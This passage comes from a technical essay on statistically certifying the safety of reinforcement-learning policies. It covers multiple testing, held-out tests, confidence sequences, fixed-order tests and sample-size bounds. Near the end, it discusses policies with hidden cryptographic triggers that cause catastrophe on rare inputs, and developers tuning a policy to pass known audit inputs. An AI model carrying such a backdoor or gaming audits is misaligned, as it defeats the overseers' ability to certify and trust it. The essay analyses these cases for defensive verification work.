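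Selection can cause the same problem even when there is only one formal test. Suppose the operator runs 1,000 geometric draws of each version and keeps the version with the lowest average cost. All the true costs are just above 0.05, but the lowest average is typically a little under 0.04. A Clopper–Pearson test that reuses the selected version's 1,000 draws passes it if they contain at most 38 hazards, which happens nearly 60% of the time.

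Published guarantees have contained this kind of mistake. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes an algorithm that returns a policy below a chosen performance level with probability at most δ, and runs it repeatedly to improve the policy further. The paper put the total probability of error over k repetitions at no more than 2δ. Thomas corrects this to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (2017). For ten repetitions at δ = 0.05, the bound rises from 10% to 50%. Thomas adds that kδ may not be tight, but because the repetitions share training data, it remains to be shown whether the formula for independent tests applies.

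*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) has a similar gap. Its algorithm splits the logs into training data and test data, updates the policy on the training data, and checks the policy's costs on the test data. If the check fails, the algorithm continues training and checks again on the same test data, up to L times. The proof divides δ among the costs but not among the L checks, so the failure probability could be as high as Lδ.

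The test data affect when training stops but not how the policy changes, so the training data alone determine the sequence of candidates. With k costs, using δ/(kL) for each bound therefore restores the guarantee, provided the bounds themselves are valid. Berducci and Grosu's bounds use Student's t, which assumes that the average is normally distributed. In their cart-pole experiment, the cost fell steadily, but five runs per setting are too few to distinguish a 5% failure probability from one several times higher.

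### A held-out test set, used once

The most direct remedy is to choose the policy on one set of data and test it on another. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) uses a small training set to find a single candidate and a larger test set for a single safety test. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) splits its data the same way. Even if the operator compared a million policies on the training set, the tester can treat the candidate as the only one, as long as none of those comparisons used the test set.

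Lu and Yi do this in a second algorithm, which learns randomised policies from simulated episodes without estimating the transition kernel. They test it on their artificial problem with eight decision states, where at most 13% of episodes may exceed the cost budget. Training takes 250,000 updates and 168 million episodes. The algorithm then picks one of the updated policies at random and runs it for 602,267 new episodes, 12.62% of which exceed the budget. Hoeffding's inequality gives a radius of 0.175 percentage points, so the upper bound is 12.79% and the policy passes.

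The true rate for this policy is 12.60%. The policy missed its training target of 12.3% but met the real limit, and only a separate test could establish that. The test used about 0.4% as many episodes as training. If the tester had instead divided δ among all 250,000 versions, the same radius would have required about 2.6 million episodes per version.

Lu and Yi pick a version at random because their theorem about training progress applies to a randomly chosen version, but the safety guarantee does not require this. The last version earned more reward (4.362, compared with 4.295) and had a true overspending rate of 12.77%. They could have tested the last version instead, as long as they chose it before seeing the validation episodes.

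If a policy fails on held-out episodes and the operator adjusts it until it passes on the same episodes, they have become training data and can no longer certify the policy. The operator can collect a new batch for each attempt, but every attempt still needs its own share of δ. For example, the operator can give the first attempt δ/2, the second δ/4 and so on, so that the total never exceeds δ. With Hoeffding's inequality and δ = 0.05, the tenth attempt needs only 3.3 times as many draws as a single test at δ.

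Splitting the data is a bigger drawback when the operator cannot collect more logs. *CSPI-MT* (2024) considers policies that act according to whether a score exceeds a cutoff. When the data are noisy, a single cutoff chosen on the first part often fails the test on the second, which leaves the policy unchanged. The method therefore tests several cutoffs and corrects for their number. *SNPL* (2025) learns and evaluates policies on the same data. It relies on algorithmic stability, which limits how strongly the selected policy can depend on any particular data. In experiments, it found more policies that met the safety constraints than other methods with the same guarantee did.

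### Dividing δ among the candidates

A tester who wants a verdict on each of N candidates can divide δ among them, as with the cost limits earlier, and test each at δ/N. This is called the Bonferroni correction.

For twenty candidates, each test has a failure probability of 0.0025. A policy with no hazards needs 117 geometric draws to pass instead of 59, because the number of draws grows only with the logarithm of N. But each draw comes from one policy, so testing all twenty takes at least 2,340 draws, compared with 59 for a held-out test of a single candidate. Dividing δ requires much less data when the tests use logged data, since the tester can reweight the same records for every candidate.

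Bonferroni corrects more than necessary when the candidates are similar, because their errors largely coincide. Simultaneous bounds use the correlation between estimates to set a smaller correction. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies these bounds to language models that generate N answers and return the one with the highest score. The method estimates how much each value of N improves on N = 1 and selects the value with the highest lower bound on that improvement. If no lower bound is positive, it keeps N = 1. The guarantees for this method and CSPI-MT are asymptotic, so they do not bound the failure probability at a particular sample size.

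The confidence sets on the transition kernel described earlier avoid counting candidates altogether, since they cover every policy at once.

### Checking results as they arrive

Repeated tests of a single policy also raise the risk of a false pass, as with the Bayesian test earlier. At δ = 0.05, a Clopper–Pearson test passes a policy after 59 draws with no hazards, 93 with one, 124 with two or 153 with three. A policy just above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing a single check at any of these points. If the tester checks at all four and stops at the first pass, the chance of a false pass is 10.6%. With unlimited checks, that chance approaches 100% for policies close enough to the limit.

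A confidence sequence gives a bound after every draw, and all of these bounds hold together with probability at least 1−δ. The tester can therefore stop at any time, for any reason. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which evaluates explanations of how neural networks work internally, builds one by giving the nth check a failure probability of 6δ/(π²n²). These shares add up to δ. For an upper bound on cost, Hoeffding's inequality becomes

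$$\langle c,\mu_\pi\rangle\le\bar X_n+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(\pi^2n^2/(6\delta)\big)}{2n}}\quad\text{for all } n.$$

For the always-slow policy, this bound typically reaches the limit after about 6,200 draws, compared with 890 for a test at a fixed sample size. Most of the increase comes from allowing for checks that nobody needs. A tester who plans five checks at 0.01 each needs only about 1,360 draws by the last check.

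Another construction uses bets, and *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) gives the general form. To test the null hypothesis that the cost is at least b, the tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it after each draw by

$$1+\lambda(b-X_t),$$

where X is the recorded cost. The tester must choose λ before seeing the draw and keep it between 0 and 1/(1−b), so that the stake never becomes negative. If the true cost is b or more, the stake does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then says that it ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The tester certifies the policy when the stake reaches 20.

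With b = 0.05 and λ = 0.865, a clean draw multiplies the stake by 1.043 and a hazard multiplies it by 0.178. The policy passes after 71 clean draws, and each hazard adds about 41 more clean draws to that requirement. The always-slow policy typically passes after about 113 draws, far fewer than 6,200, because the bets exploit how rarely a safe policy's cost differs from zero. This λ is best for a policy with the always-slow policy's cost. A poor choice of λ delays the pass or may prevent it, but the probability of a false pass stays below δ.

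A confidence sequence allows repeated checks of one policy, but its guarantee does not cover a choice among several. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes agents that check their statistics in every round and may then accept a change or restart. It accumulates evidence separately for each policy version. A simple way to cover twenty versions is to raise the evidence threshold for each from 20 to 400, which doubles the typical number of draws. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses confidence sequences for the values of several policies to identify the best one while data are still arriving.

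These guarantees are weaker if the quantity under test changes over time. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) limits the chance that its procedure ever certifies a threshold before that threshold becomes safe. Its theorem requires that a threshold, once safe, stays safe for the rest of the monitoring period. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) does not assume stable conditions, but it guarantees only that, with high probability, each certified candidate met its risk limit at some point before certification. A candidate may no longer meet that limit when it is certified, so the method adds a buffer before using it to control a system.

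### Testing in a fixed order

A tester who can guess which candidates are safest can test many of them without dividing δ. Before seeing the test data, the tester lists the candidates from likely safest to least safe. The tester then tests each one in that order at the full δ and stops at the first failure. Every candidate that passes is certified.

This works because the procedure can make its first error only by passing the first unsafe candidate in the list, which happens with probability at most δ. Passing the safe candidates before it is not an error, and the procedure can pass later unsafe candidates only if it has already passed this one.

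Suppose the tester has eleven versions of the two-state policy, which choose "fast" 0%, 10%, 20%, ..., 100% of the time, and the 60% version is the first unsafe one. If the tester tests them in this order with 1,000 geometric draws per version, the 30% version passes about 87% of the time. If the tester divides δ equally among the eleven versions instead, the 30% version passes only 53% of the time. The fixed order also saves draws, since the tester doesn't have to run the versions after the first failure.

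*Learn then Test* (2021) proves that any order is valid, but a bad order can make the procedure useless. An operator who starts with the most rewarding version, "always fast", would fail the first test and certify nothing. To reduce this risk, the procedure can start at several places in the list and divide δ among the starting points instead of among all the candidates. The tester may use training data to choose the order.

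### A certificate for a training set

Haroon and Fleming use a fixed-order test to select training data from a pool of recorded trajectories, some of which exceed a cost budget. A network trained on comparisons of short clips scores each trajectory for safety. The candidates are twelve nested selections, from the top-scoring 15% of trajectories to the top 70%. The procedure aims to certify that at most 25% of the trajectories in a selection are unsafe, with δ = 0.1.

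Haroon and Fleming draw 200 trajectories at random from the pool and label each one as over or within budget. About 30 typically belong to the smallest selection. If just over 25% of that selection were unsafe, the chance of finding four or fewer unsafe trajectories among 30 would be just under 10%. The selection therefore passes if at most four of the 30, or 13%, are unsafe. They calculate this probability exactly, using the hypergeometric distribution because they sample without replacement from a finite pool. The procedure then tests the next larger selection, continues until one fails, and returns the last one that passed.

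The proof does not assume that larger selections contain a higher share of unsafe trajectories, so the procedure remains valid when they don't, though it may stop early. On the navigation task PointGoal1, the procedure certifies a selection in 65% of random samples, compared with about 30% when δ is divided among the twelve selections.

This certificate covers the share of unsafe episodes in a training set, not a policy trained on that set. On PointCircle2, policies trained only on trajectories within budget had an average cost of 44.2, against a limit of 25. On CarRun, more than half of the recorded trajectories exceeded the budget, yet a policy that copied all of them had a cost of 0.7, against a limit of 10. Copying errors can make a policy less safe than its data, while averaging over many trajectories can make it safer.

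The training-set certificate is still useful because the operator can get it before training or running any policy and then give the selected data to different learning methods. Haroon and Fleming retrained another method on certified selections from four tasks, and all 36 resulting policies had average costs within the limit. But on CarRun, the same method exceeded the limit in one of three runs, even though only 5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe.

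### How often a certificate is wrong

It is tempting to read δ = 0.1 as "at most 10% of certificates are wrong". In fact δ limits the probability that the procedure issues a certificate and that the certificate is false. The probability that a certificate is false, given that the procedure has issued one, is

$$\Pr(\text{false}\mid\text{certified})=\frac{\Pr(\text{certified and false})}{\Pr(\text{certified})}\le\frac{\delta}{\Pr(\text{certified})}.$$

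If the procedure rarely certifies anything, this can be much larger than δ. Haroon and Fleming measured both probabilities by repeating the selection procedure with 2,000 new samples of 200 labels for each of three scoring networks.

| Task | Samples that led to a certificate | Samples that led to a false certificate | Share of certificates that were false | Upper limit from δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
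| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% | 15% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% | 42% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 4.7% | 100% | 100% |

The guarantee holds in all three tasks, since false certificates never occur in more than 10% of samples. But the certificates are not equally trustworthy. In PointGoal2, none of the selections that passed met the 25% limit, so a certificate could result only from an unrepresentative sample. (A false certificate here means that the training set contained too many unsafe trajectories. The five policies trained for PointGoal2 all passed the separate test of expected cost.)

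The certification rate would therefore help a reader judge a certificate, but someone with a single sample does not know it. Haroon and Fleming estimate it from the labels they already have and use a cautious version of the estimate in the formula above. The procedure certified at least 10% of the time in 24 combinations of task and scoring network, and the resulting limit was correct in all 24. The limit was correct in only one of the other 16 combinations, where certificates were rarer and most likely to be false.

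Estimating the chance of error directly from the sample that led to the certificate gave an average of 4%, while the actual figure was 43%. The procedure certifies when a sample looks cleaner than the pool, so an estimate from that same sample understates the chance of error.

The mix of candidates matters in the same way when an operator tests many policies. Suppose 90 of 100 candidates are just above the cost limit and 10 are safe. With δ = 0.05 and a power of one half, the operator should expect 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 false certificates and 10 × 0.5 = 5 true ones. Nearly half of the certified policies would be unsafe, even though every test is valid.

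Raising the power to 95% gives 9.5 true certificates, but 32% of all certificates are still false. Reducing δ to 0.005 while keeping the power at one half lowers the false share to 8%, but this takes more draws. The share also depends on how unsafe the bad candidates are. The always-fast policy passes a test of 59 clean draws only 0.6% of the time, so 90 policies like it would produce about 0.6 false certificates instead of 4.5. The tester usually does not know the mix of candidates, and δ contains no information about it.

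Some methods instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false passes among all passes, counted as zero when nothing passes. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) uses this limit to test many candidates on one test set, then collects more data with those that pass. It allows more candidates to pass than a limit on the chance of any false pass would. This suits an operator who runs many policies and can tolerate a few bad ones. An operator who deploys one certified policy, picked at random, also has at most the stated chance of deploying an unsafe one. This guarantee no longer holds if the operator picks the certified policy with the highest reward. In the two-state problem, where fast moves earn the reward, that choice favours the policies most likely to have passed by mistake.

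## How many samples are needed, and what a finite budget cannot show

The even mix is safe, but most of the tests so far need thousands or tens of thousands of draws to certify it. A better formula can reduce that number only so much, because the policy's margin is 0.0028 and a policy slightly over the limit would produce almost the same data.

### Why a small margin needs many episodes

Suppose a safe policy's recorded cost has mean b − m and variance σ², and let p(x) be the probability of recording a cost of x. We can construct an unsafe policy that is hard to tell apart from it by giving each cost the probability

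$$q(x)=p(x)\left[1+\frac{m\,(x-b+m)}{\sigma^2}\right].$$

High costs become slightly more common and low costs slightly less common. The probabilities still sum to 1, and the mean rises by m, to the limit b. A tiny further increase puts it above the limit. (The margin must be small enough that no probability becomes negative.)

The KL divergence between p and q is about m²/(2σ²) for one episode, and it adds up over independent episodes. A test turns n episodes into a verdict, and processing data cannot increase the divergence. If the test refuses the safe policy with probability at most β and passes the unsafe one with probability at most δ, then approximately

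$$\frac{n\,m^2}{2\sigma^2}\ \ge\ (1-\beta)\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\delta}+\beta\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\delta}.$$

With both error probabilities at 0.05, the right side is 2.65, so n must be at least 5.3σ²/m². Halving the margin quadruples the minimum number of episodes. For the even mix, the minimum is about 30,000 geometric draws. The bound applies to every test that uses only the recorded costs and must work for any cost distribution.

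When the costs are 0 or 1 and the number of draws is fixed, the true minimum is about twice the lower bound of 30,000 draws. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test between two known distributions compares the likelihood of the data under each, which here means counting the draws that end in H. The Clopper–Pearson test uses the same count, so the 62,000 draws it needs for 95% power are close to the minimum. A tester who can stop early may need fewer draws on average, because the lower bound also applies to the average length of a sequential test, and a well-chosen sequential test comes close to it.

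Other kinds of data can lower the minimum. For the even mix, whole discounted totals have a variance of 0.0019, compared with 0.0449 for geometric draws, which reduces the bound to about 1,250 episodes. Knowing the system also helps, because it rules out some unsafe alternatives. For example, a tester who knows that H always releases the system after one step can ignore any distribution q that no such system could produce.

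### Planning for both kinds of error

A test's radius is roughly zσ/√n, where z is 1.645 for a failure probability of 0.05. At the sample size where the radius equals the margin, a safe policy passes only half the time. For it to pass 95% of the time, the margin must be twice the radius, with one radius to guard against false passes and the other to guard against false refusals. For a fixed margin, this means halving the radius, which takes four times as many samples.

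The table gives approximate numbers of geometric draws for policies in the two-state problem, with a limit of 0.05.

| Share of "fast" | True cost | Margin | Draws for 50% power | Draws for 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0322 | 0.0178 | 410 | 1,330 |
| 40% | 0.0398 | 0.0102 | 1,220 | 4,400 |
| 50% | 0.0472 | 0.0028 | 16,000 | 62,000 |
| 53% | 0.0494 | 0.0006 | 320,000 | 1.3 million |

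The ratio is a little below four in the upper rows because the costs of a safer policy vary less than those of a policy at the limit. The linear program's optimal policy, which goes fast about 54% of the time, has no margin, so its chance of passing is at most 5% however many draws are taken. An operator who wants a certificate should train for a lower limit than the one being certified. Going fast 40% of the time instead of 53% gives up about a quarter of the reward and reduces the number of draws needed from 1.3 million to 4,400.

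The factor of four applies only when the radius matches the actual variation in the data. Hoeffding's radius is about three and a half times too wide for the even mix, so going from 50% to 95% power raises the required sample only from 186,000 to 308,000. A tester who used Hoeffding's inequality to plan for both errors would multiply by four and take about 745,000 draws, more than twice as many as necessary.

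The tester does not know the true cost when planning, but can use the indifference region described earlier to choose the sample size. If that region runs from 0.04 to 0.05, about 4,600 draws give at least 95% power for every policy with a cost of 0.04 or less.

### Rare events and the rule of three

For a rare disaster, the relevant limit is on the share of episodes in which it happens. If none of n episodes contains the event, the 95% upper bound U on its probability solves (1−U)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n this gives

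$$U\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that a disaster happens in at most one of 10,000 episodes takes about 30,000 episodes with no disasters. If each episode takes a minute on one robot, the test runs for about three weeks. If one disaster occurs during the test, the same claim needs about 47,000 episodes, and if two occur, it needs about 63,000.

Without other information, about 30,000 clean episodes are the fewest that can certify a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 at δ = 0.05. A two-point argument shows why. A policy with a failure rate just above 1 in 10,000 has nearly a 5% chance of completing 30,000 episodes without a failure, so any procedure that required a shorter clean run would certify this policy more often than δ allows.

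The test also often rejects safe policies. A policy that fails in one of 20,000 episodes, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 episodes without a failure. To pass 95% of the time, a policy has to be about 58 times safer than the limit. A longer test that allows a few failures is often better. A policy ten times safer than the limit has a 74% chance of passing the 30,000-episode test, but a 97% chance of passing a 63,000-episode test that allows up to two failures.

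### Importance sampling

A simulator can produce disasters more often than they occur naturally. Suppose a simulated drone crashes whenever a gust exceeds 3.72 standard deviations, which happens in one of 10,000 runs. The tester does not know this threshold, but trial runs suggest that strong gusts are the problem. Importance sampling therefore draws strong gusts more often. If the gust distribution is centred on 3.72 instead of 0, about half of the runs end in a crash. The tester then weights each crash by the gust's natural probability density divided by its density in the test.

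To estimate the crash rate with a relative standard error of 10%, this method needs about 420 runs, while ordinary sampling needs a million. The weights work as they do in off-policy evaluation, but they correct for a change in the environment's randomness instead of a change in the policy.

The estimate can be too low if the drone also fails in a way the tester did not expect. If equally strong gusts from the opposite direction also crash the drone, the true rate is two in 10,000. The shifted distribution almost never produces such a gust, so the estimate stays near one in 10,000, and its standard error stays small despite the missed crashes.

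Drawing a tenth of the gusts from the natural distribution keeps every weight below 10, which makes a valid confidence bound possible. But the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound is then 86/n for n runs, and it takes 860,000 runs to bring that term alone down to one in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, 30,000 runs without a crash are enough to bound the crash probability at that level.

Importance sampling therefore helps with certification mainly when the tester can prove where failures cannot happen. If the tester can prove from physics that the drone crashes only in gusts above three standard deviations from one direction, each crash has a weight of at most 0.0144. About 1,450 runs are then typically enough to certify a limit of two crashes in 10,000, compared with about 60,000 runs of ordinary sampling.

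### Searching for failures

In adversarial search, an optimiser adjusts the starting state, the weather or the sensor noise to make the policy fail. Within minutes it can find a failure that random testing would miss for years, giving engineers a concrete case to study. One such case disproves a claim that the policy never fails, but not a claim about the failure rate, because the conditions the search found may be extremely unlikely in operation.

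A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret than a random sample with none. Thirty thousand random episodes without a failure bound the failure rate because we can calculate how likely that result would be if the rate were higher. We usually can't do this for a search, because the optimiser's attempts depend on one another and concentrate on the conditions it scores as promising. A million attempts may cover only one small region. To get a bound, we would need to know the probability that the search finds a failure when one exists. Testers can plant known failures and count how many the search finds, but this only measures its success on the failures they thought to plant.

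An exhaustive search amounts to a proof because it checks every possible case. If the search is not exhaustive, the tester should run it first, fix the failures it finds, and then freeze the policy and test it on random episodes.

### Finding a safe policy

The number of samples needed to test one given policy depends on its margin and variance, not on the number of states. A learning algorithm also has to choose among many policies, which takes data from across the state space. Vaswani and colleagues worked out how much data such an algorithm needs when it has access to a generative model.

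The algorithm samples the same number of next states for every state-action pair and uses them to estimate the transition kernel. It then adds the constraint to the objective with a weight (a Lagrange multiplier), solves the resulting unconstrained problem, and adjusts the weight according to how the solution compares with the constraint's limit. After many rounds, it returns a mixture that picks one of the solutions at random at the start of each episode.

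In the two-state problem, each solution is either always slow or always fast. The mixture is therefore a version of the coin-tossing controller from the first section. If the mixture just meets the limit of 0.05, about 56% of episodes follow the always-fast policy, which breaks the limit on its own.

Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the numbers of samples required for relaxed feasibility (an excess of up to ε) and strict feasibility (no excess) are

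$$\text{relaxed: }\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},\qquad \text{strict: }\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

The relaxed rate is the same as for a problem with no cost limit. The strict rate also depends on the Slater constant ζ, which is the gap between the limit and the cost of the safest policy. The rate rises as this gap shrinks. The algorithm needs ζ as an input, but the learner can estimate it to within a factor of two from additional samples.

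These formulas use unscaled totals, which makes strict feasibility look worse at long horizons than it is. Let ε̄ = (1−γ)ε and ζ̄ = (1−γ)ζ be the same quantities on the normalised scale. The rates become

$$\text{relaxed: }\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)\bar\varepsilon^2},\qquad \text{strict: }\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)\bar\varepsilon^2\bar\zeta^2},$$

so strict feasibility multiplies the sample by 1/ζ̄². With the two-state problem's ζ̄ of 0.0411, the factor is about 590. For a problem with 100 states, five actions, γ = 0.9, ε̄ = 0.01 and the same ζ̄, the formulas give 50 million samples for relaxed feasibility and 30 billion for strict, before constants and logarithms.

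The extra factor of 1/ζ̄² comes from the algorithm's safety margin. Suppose the algorithm tightens the cost limit by Δ̄ to allow for estimation error. It can meet the tighter limit by mixing the best safe policy with the safest one, whose cost is ζ̄ below the original limit. The safest policy must then make up Δ̄/ζ̄ of the mixture, and the reward can fall by as much as that share. To lose at most ε̄ in reward, the algorithm can tighten the limit by no more than ε̄ζ̄, so it has to estimate costs to that accuracy instead of ε̄. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the accuracy, so it increases by a factor of 1/ζ̄².

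Vaswani and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches the strict rate up to logarithmic factors, so later algorithms cannot improve the worst case by much without changing the problem. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) change it in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* by letting the learner train in simulation on many related tasks before the real one. The number of samples needed from the real task is then proportional to C/ε², where C measures how varied the tasks are and can be much smaller than |S||A|.

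The algorithm also keeps every policy it tries on the real task within the limit, with high probability. It requires one policy that is safe by a fixed margin on every possible task, and the simulation must cover the kind of task the learner will face. Most of the sampling happens in the simulator, where violations do no harm.

### A lower bound for chance constraints

Lu and Yi's lower bound for chance constraints has the same two terms as the upper bound given earlier. One term is for estimating reward, and the other, proportional to 1/((1−γ)m²), is for certifying safety. The lower bound applies even to learners that only have to succeed with probability 2/3, so neither sample requirement can be avoided in the worst case.

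The safety term is added to the sample size here, whereas strict feasibility for expected cost multiplies the whole sample size by 1/ζ̄². The margin m is a difference in probability, the amount by which the comparison policy's chance of overspending, after rounding, falls below the permitted share η. The Slater constant is a difference in expected cost, and it describes the safest policy instead of the comparison policy. Because the two quantities measure different things, the additive term does not show that chance constraints are easier to learn.

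The two guarantees also compare the learned policy's reward with that of different policies. Vaswani and colleagues use the best policy that meets the limit, even if that policy has no margin. Lu and Yi use the best policy with a margin of m in the solver's class, so their bound does not include the reward lost by requiring that margin.

For expected cost, the mixing argument above limits this loss. The argument does not apply to Lu and Yi's deterministic policies, because a mixture of two of them is generally not deterministic. A small margin could therefore rule out every rewarding policy in their setting.

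### What labels cost in practice

Haroon and Fleming measured how the number of labels affects certification with their training-set certificate. The purity margin is the difference between the certificate's 25% limit on unsafe trajectories and the lowest unsafe share among the nested selections.

They derive an exact formula for the probability of getting a certificate. The procedure issues a certificate only if the smallest selection passes, so the probability depends on the size of the pool, the size of that selection, the number of unsafe trajectories in the selection, and the number of labels. Across 100 combinations of task, scoring network and sample size, the formula's predictions differed from resampled rates by 1.9 percentage points on average. The table shows the predictions, averaged over three scoring networks.

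| Task | 50 labels | 100 labels | 200 labels | 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 14% | 36% | 65% | 93% |
| Walker2d | 12% | 28% | 50% | 81% |
| CarGoal1 | 8% | 18% | 34% | 59% |
| HalfCheetah | 7% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| PointGoal2 | 3% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

For a 50% chance of a certificate, a tester needs between 100 and 200 labels on PointGoal1, about 200 on Walker2d, and more than 400 on HalfCheetah. The variance-over-margin rule gives similar numbers. With one scoring network, 12.2% of the trajectories in the smallest PointGoal1 selection were unsafe, which left a margin of 12.8 percentage points. At δ = 0.1, the confidence radius shrinks to this margin after about 19 labels. Only 15% of the labelled trajectories fall in that selection, so the tester needs about 125 labels in all.

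Haroon and Fleming report that the number of labels needed rises as a power of the inverse margin, but less steeply than expected for a test of one fixed selection. They attribute this to larger samples reaching further down the list of selections. But this conflicts with their formula, in which only the first selection determines whether there is a certificate. A more likely reason is that they sample without replacement from a finite pool, so a large sample leaves less of the pool unknown.

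More labels do not help when the margin is zero or negative. If every candidate selection breaks the limit, any certificate is false, so the guarantee limits the probability of getting one to at most δ, however many labels are used. Haroon and Fleming tested this on 198 artificial pools, which they made cleaner or dirtier by removing trajectories. With 200 labels, pools with no positive margin received a certificate in at most 8% of samples, and the rate rose to nearly 100% at a margin of about 20 percentage points.

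### The argument that safe policies have measure zero

A more radical objection is that no amount of testing could be enough. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that safe policies are almost impossible to find and that checking whether a policy is safe is computationally intractable. The argument has four premises:

- Capable systems are highly expressive, meaning that they can produce any pattern of safe and unsafe outputs on a large finite set of inputs.
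- A system counts as safe only if it causes no catastrophe on any possible input.
- The risk of catastrophe never falls as the system's error rate rises.
- Society tolerates less error as systems become more capable, and the tolerated error rate approaches zero.

A set of policies has measure zero if a randomly chosen policy has probability zero of belonging to it, just as a random point in a square has probability zero of landing exactly on a given line. This can happen when the requirement is exact. For example, in a version of the two-state problem where slow moves never lead to H, only the policy that never goes fast has a cost of exactly zero, and that policy is a single point among all possible shares of fast moves.

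With a cost limit of 0.05, however, every policy in the original problem that goes fast at most 54% of the time is safe. A claim with a tolerance therefore avoids the difficulty if some policy's cost is strictly below the limit. Small changes to that policy's action probabilities change its cost only slightly, so nearby policies are safe too.

Yao claims that the result still holds when a tolerance is allowed, but the proofs do not support this. One proof concerns networks that stay at least a fixed distance from unsafe behaviour. Yao assumes that a network's distance from unsafe behaviour changes continuously with its parameters, then argues that an arbitrarily small change can always make a safe network unsafe. But if a network exceeds the required distance, continuity implies that all sufficiently similar networks do too. In another proof, Yao treats the policies that meet a loose tolerance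 as a subset of those that meet a stricter one, when in fact every policy that meets the stricter tolerance also meets the looser one.

Random sampling also produced safe policies in Yao's own simulation, where 0.372% of 50,000 random linear policies, or about one in 270, had a hazard probability below 0.01. Such policies are rare but far from measure zero, and training doesn't choose policies at random. Optimisation can even reach a single exact point, as the linear program does when it returns the policy exactly at the cost limit.

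If safe policies are rare, certificates remain valid, but a larger share of the certified policies will be unsafe, as in the earlier example with 90 unsafe candidates and 10 safe ones.

### Hard verification and hidden triggers

For the argument about checking, Yao takes a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables and constructs a policy that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on the rest. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ inputs, and deciding whether it is true for all of them is coNP-complete. No known algorithm solves such problems efficiently in every case, although a single input that makes the formula false is enough to show that the policy is not perfectly safe.

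This reduction holds for perfect safety and for error tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of variables in the formula. Above that, a policy is acceptable even if its formula is false for one input, so certifying the policy no longer requires determining whether the formula is always true. Yao argues that high-impact systems need an error rate of at most one in a billion and that certifying this rate is intractable. But at that tolerance the reduction covers only formulas with at most 29 variables, and a computer can check all of their inputs, of which there are at most about 540 million. For larger formulas, random testing can certify the error rate with about three billion tests that produce no errors, regardless of the number of variables.

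Three billion episodes is still a large number, so this part of the argument holds. Each tenfold reduction in the tolerated rate requires ten times as many clean episodes. A system that makes 1,000 independent decisions per second could complete a test of three billion decisions in 35 days, but successive decisions are rarely independent. Three billion one-minute episodes would take about 5,700 years on a single machine.

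Yao also describes a policy with a hidden trigger, which ordinary testing would quickly expose. The policy contains a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key, and it causes a catastrophe whenever the first bit of the output is 1. That bit is 1 for about half of all inputs, so a test of ten random inputs would miss the trigger only about once in 1,000 times. Detecting this behaviour therefore does not require breaking the cryptography, contrary to Yao's claim.

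Requiring the first 40 bits to be 1 would fix the construction. About one in a trillion random inputs would then contain the trigger, and 30,000 test episodes would almost certainly not include one. A certificate that the policy fails on at most one in 10,000 inputs would still be correct for inputs drawn from the test distribution, but someone who knew a triggering input could use it to cause a catastrophe every time.

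The two-point argument shows why sampling cannot rule out rare differences between policies. If two policies behave identically except on inputs that occur with probability r, a test of n random inputs produces the same data for both with probability (1−r)ⁿ, and no analysis of that data can tell them apart. If r is one in a trillion, the tester would need about three trillion inputs for a 95% chance of seeing any difference.

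Yao also notes that for any finite set of audit inputs, there is a policy that behaves safely on all of them and catastrophically on some other input. Developers who know the audit inputs in advance can build or train a policy that passes the audit but fails on most other inputs. Drawing the inputs at random after freezing the policy guards against this, because a policy with a failure rate above 3/n has at most about a 5% chance of passing all n tests. The tests can still miss rarer failures, and an expressive policy may behave in any way on untested inputs.

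## When deployment differs from the tested conditions

More test episodes reduce sampling error, but they all come from the test conditions. If the system behaves differently in deployment, a certificate based on a million episodes can be as wrong as one based on a thousand. If any of the five assumptions below fails, a larger sample cannot correct the resulting error.

| Assumption | How its failure shows | What the tester can do |
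|---|---|---|
| The transition kernel stays the same | Transition frequencies in the deployment log differ from those in the test | Certify a range of kernels, or test again |
| Episodes start in the same states | Episodes begin in states that were rare or absent in the test | Certify each starting state separately |
| The deployed policy is the tested one | The software version or the action frequencies change | Test the new policy, or bound the effect of the change |
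| The state contains everything that matters | The next state depends on earlier events as well as on the current state | Add the missing variable, or test whole episodes |
| The cost function measures the harm | Injuries, repairs or complaints have no matching cost in the log | Have someone check random episodes independently |

### A changed environment

The earlier bound for an estimated kernel also applies when the kernel changes after the test. If the total absolute change in each transition row is at most ε, the normalised cost changes by at most γε/(2(1−γ)). At γ = 0.99, a change of 0.001 in every row can change the cost by up to 0.0495, almost the entire limit of 0.05.

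Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the exact worst case. They follow the overlap between the state distributions under the old and new kernels. The overlap is complete at the start, and each step preserves at least a share 1−ε/2 of it. After t steps, at least (1−ε/2)^t of the probability is still in the same states, and only the rest can have a different cost. Adding up the discounted steps gives a largest possible change of

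$$\frac{\gamma\varepsilon/2}{1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon/2}.$$

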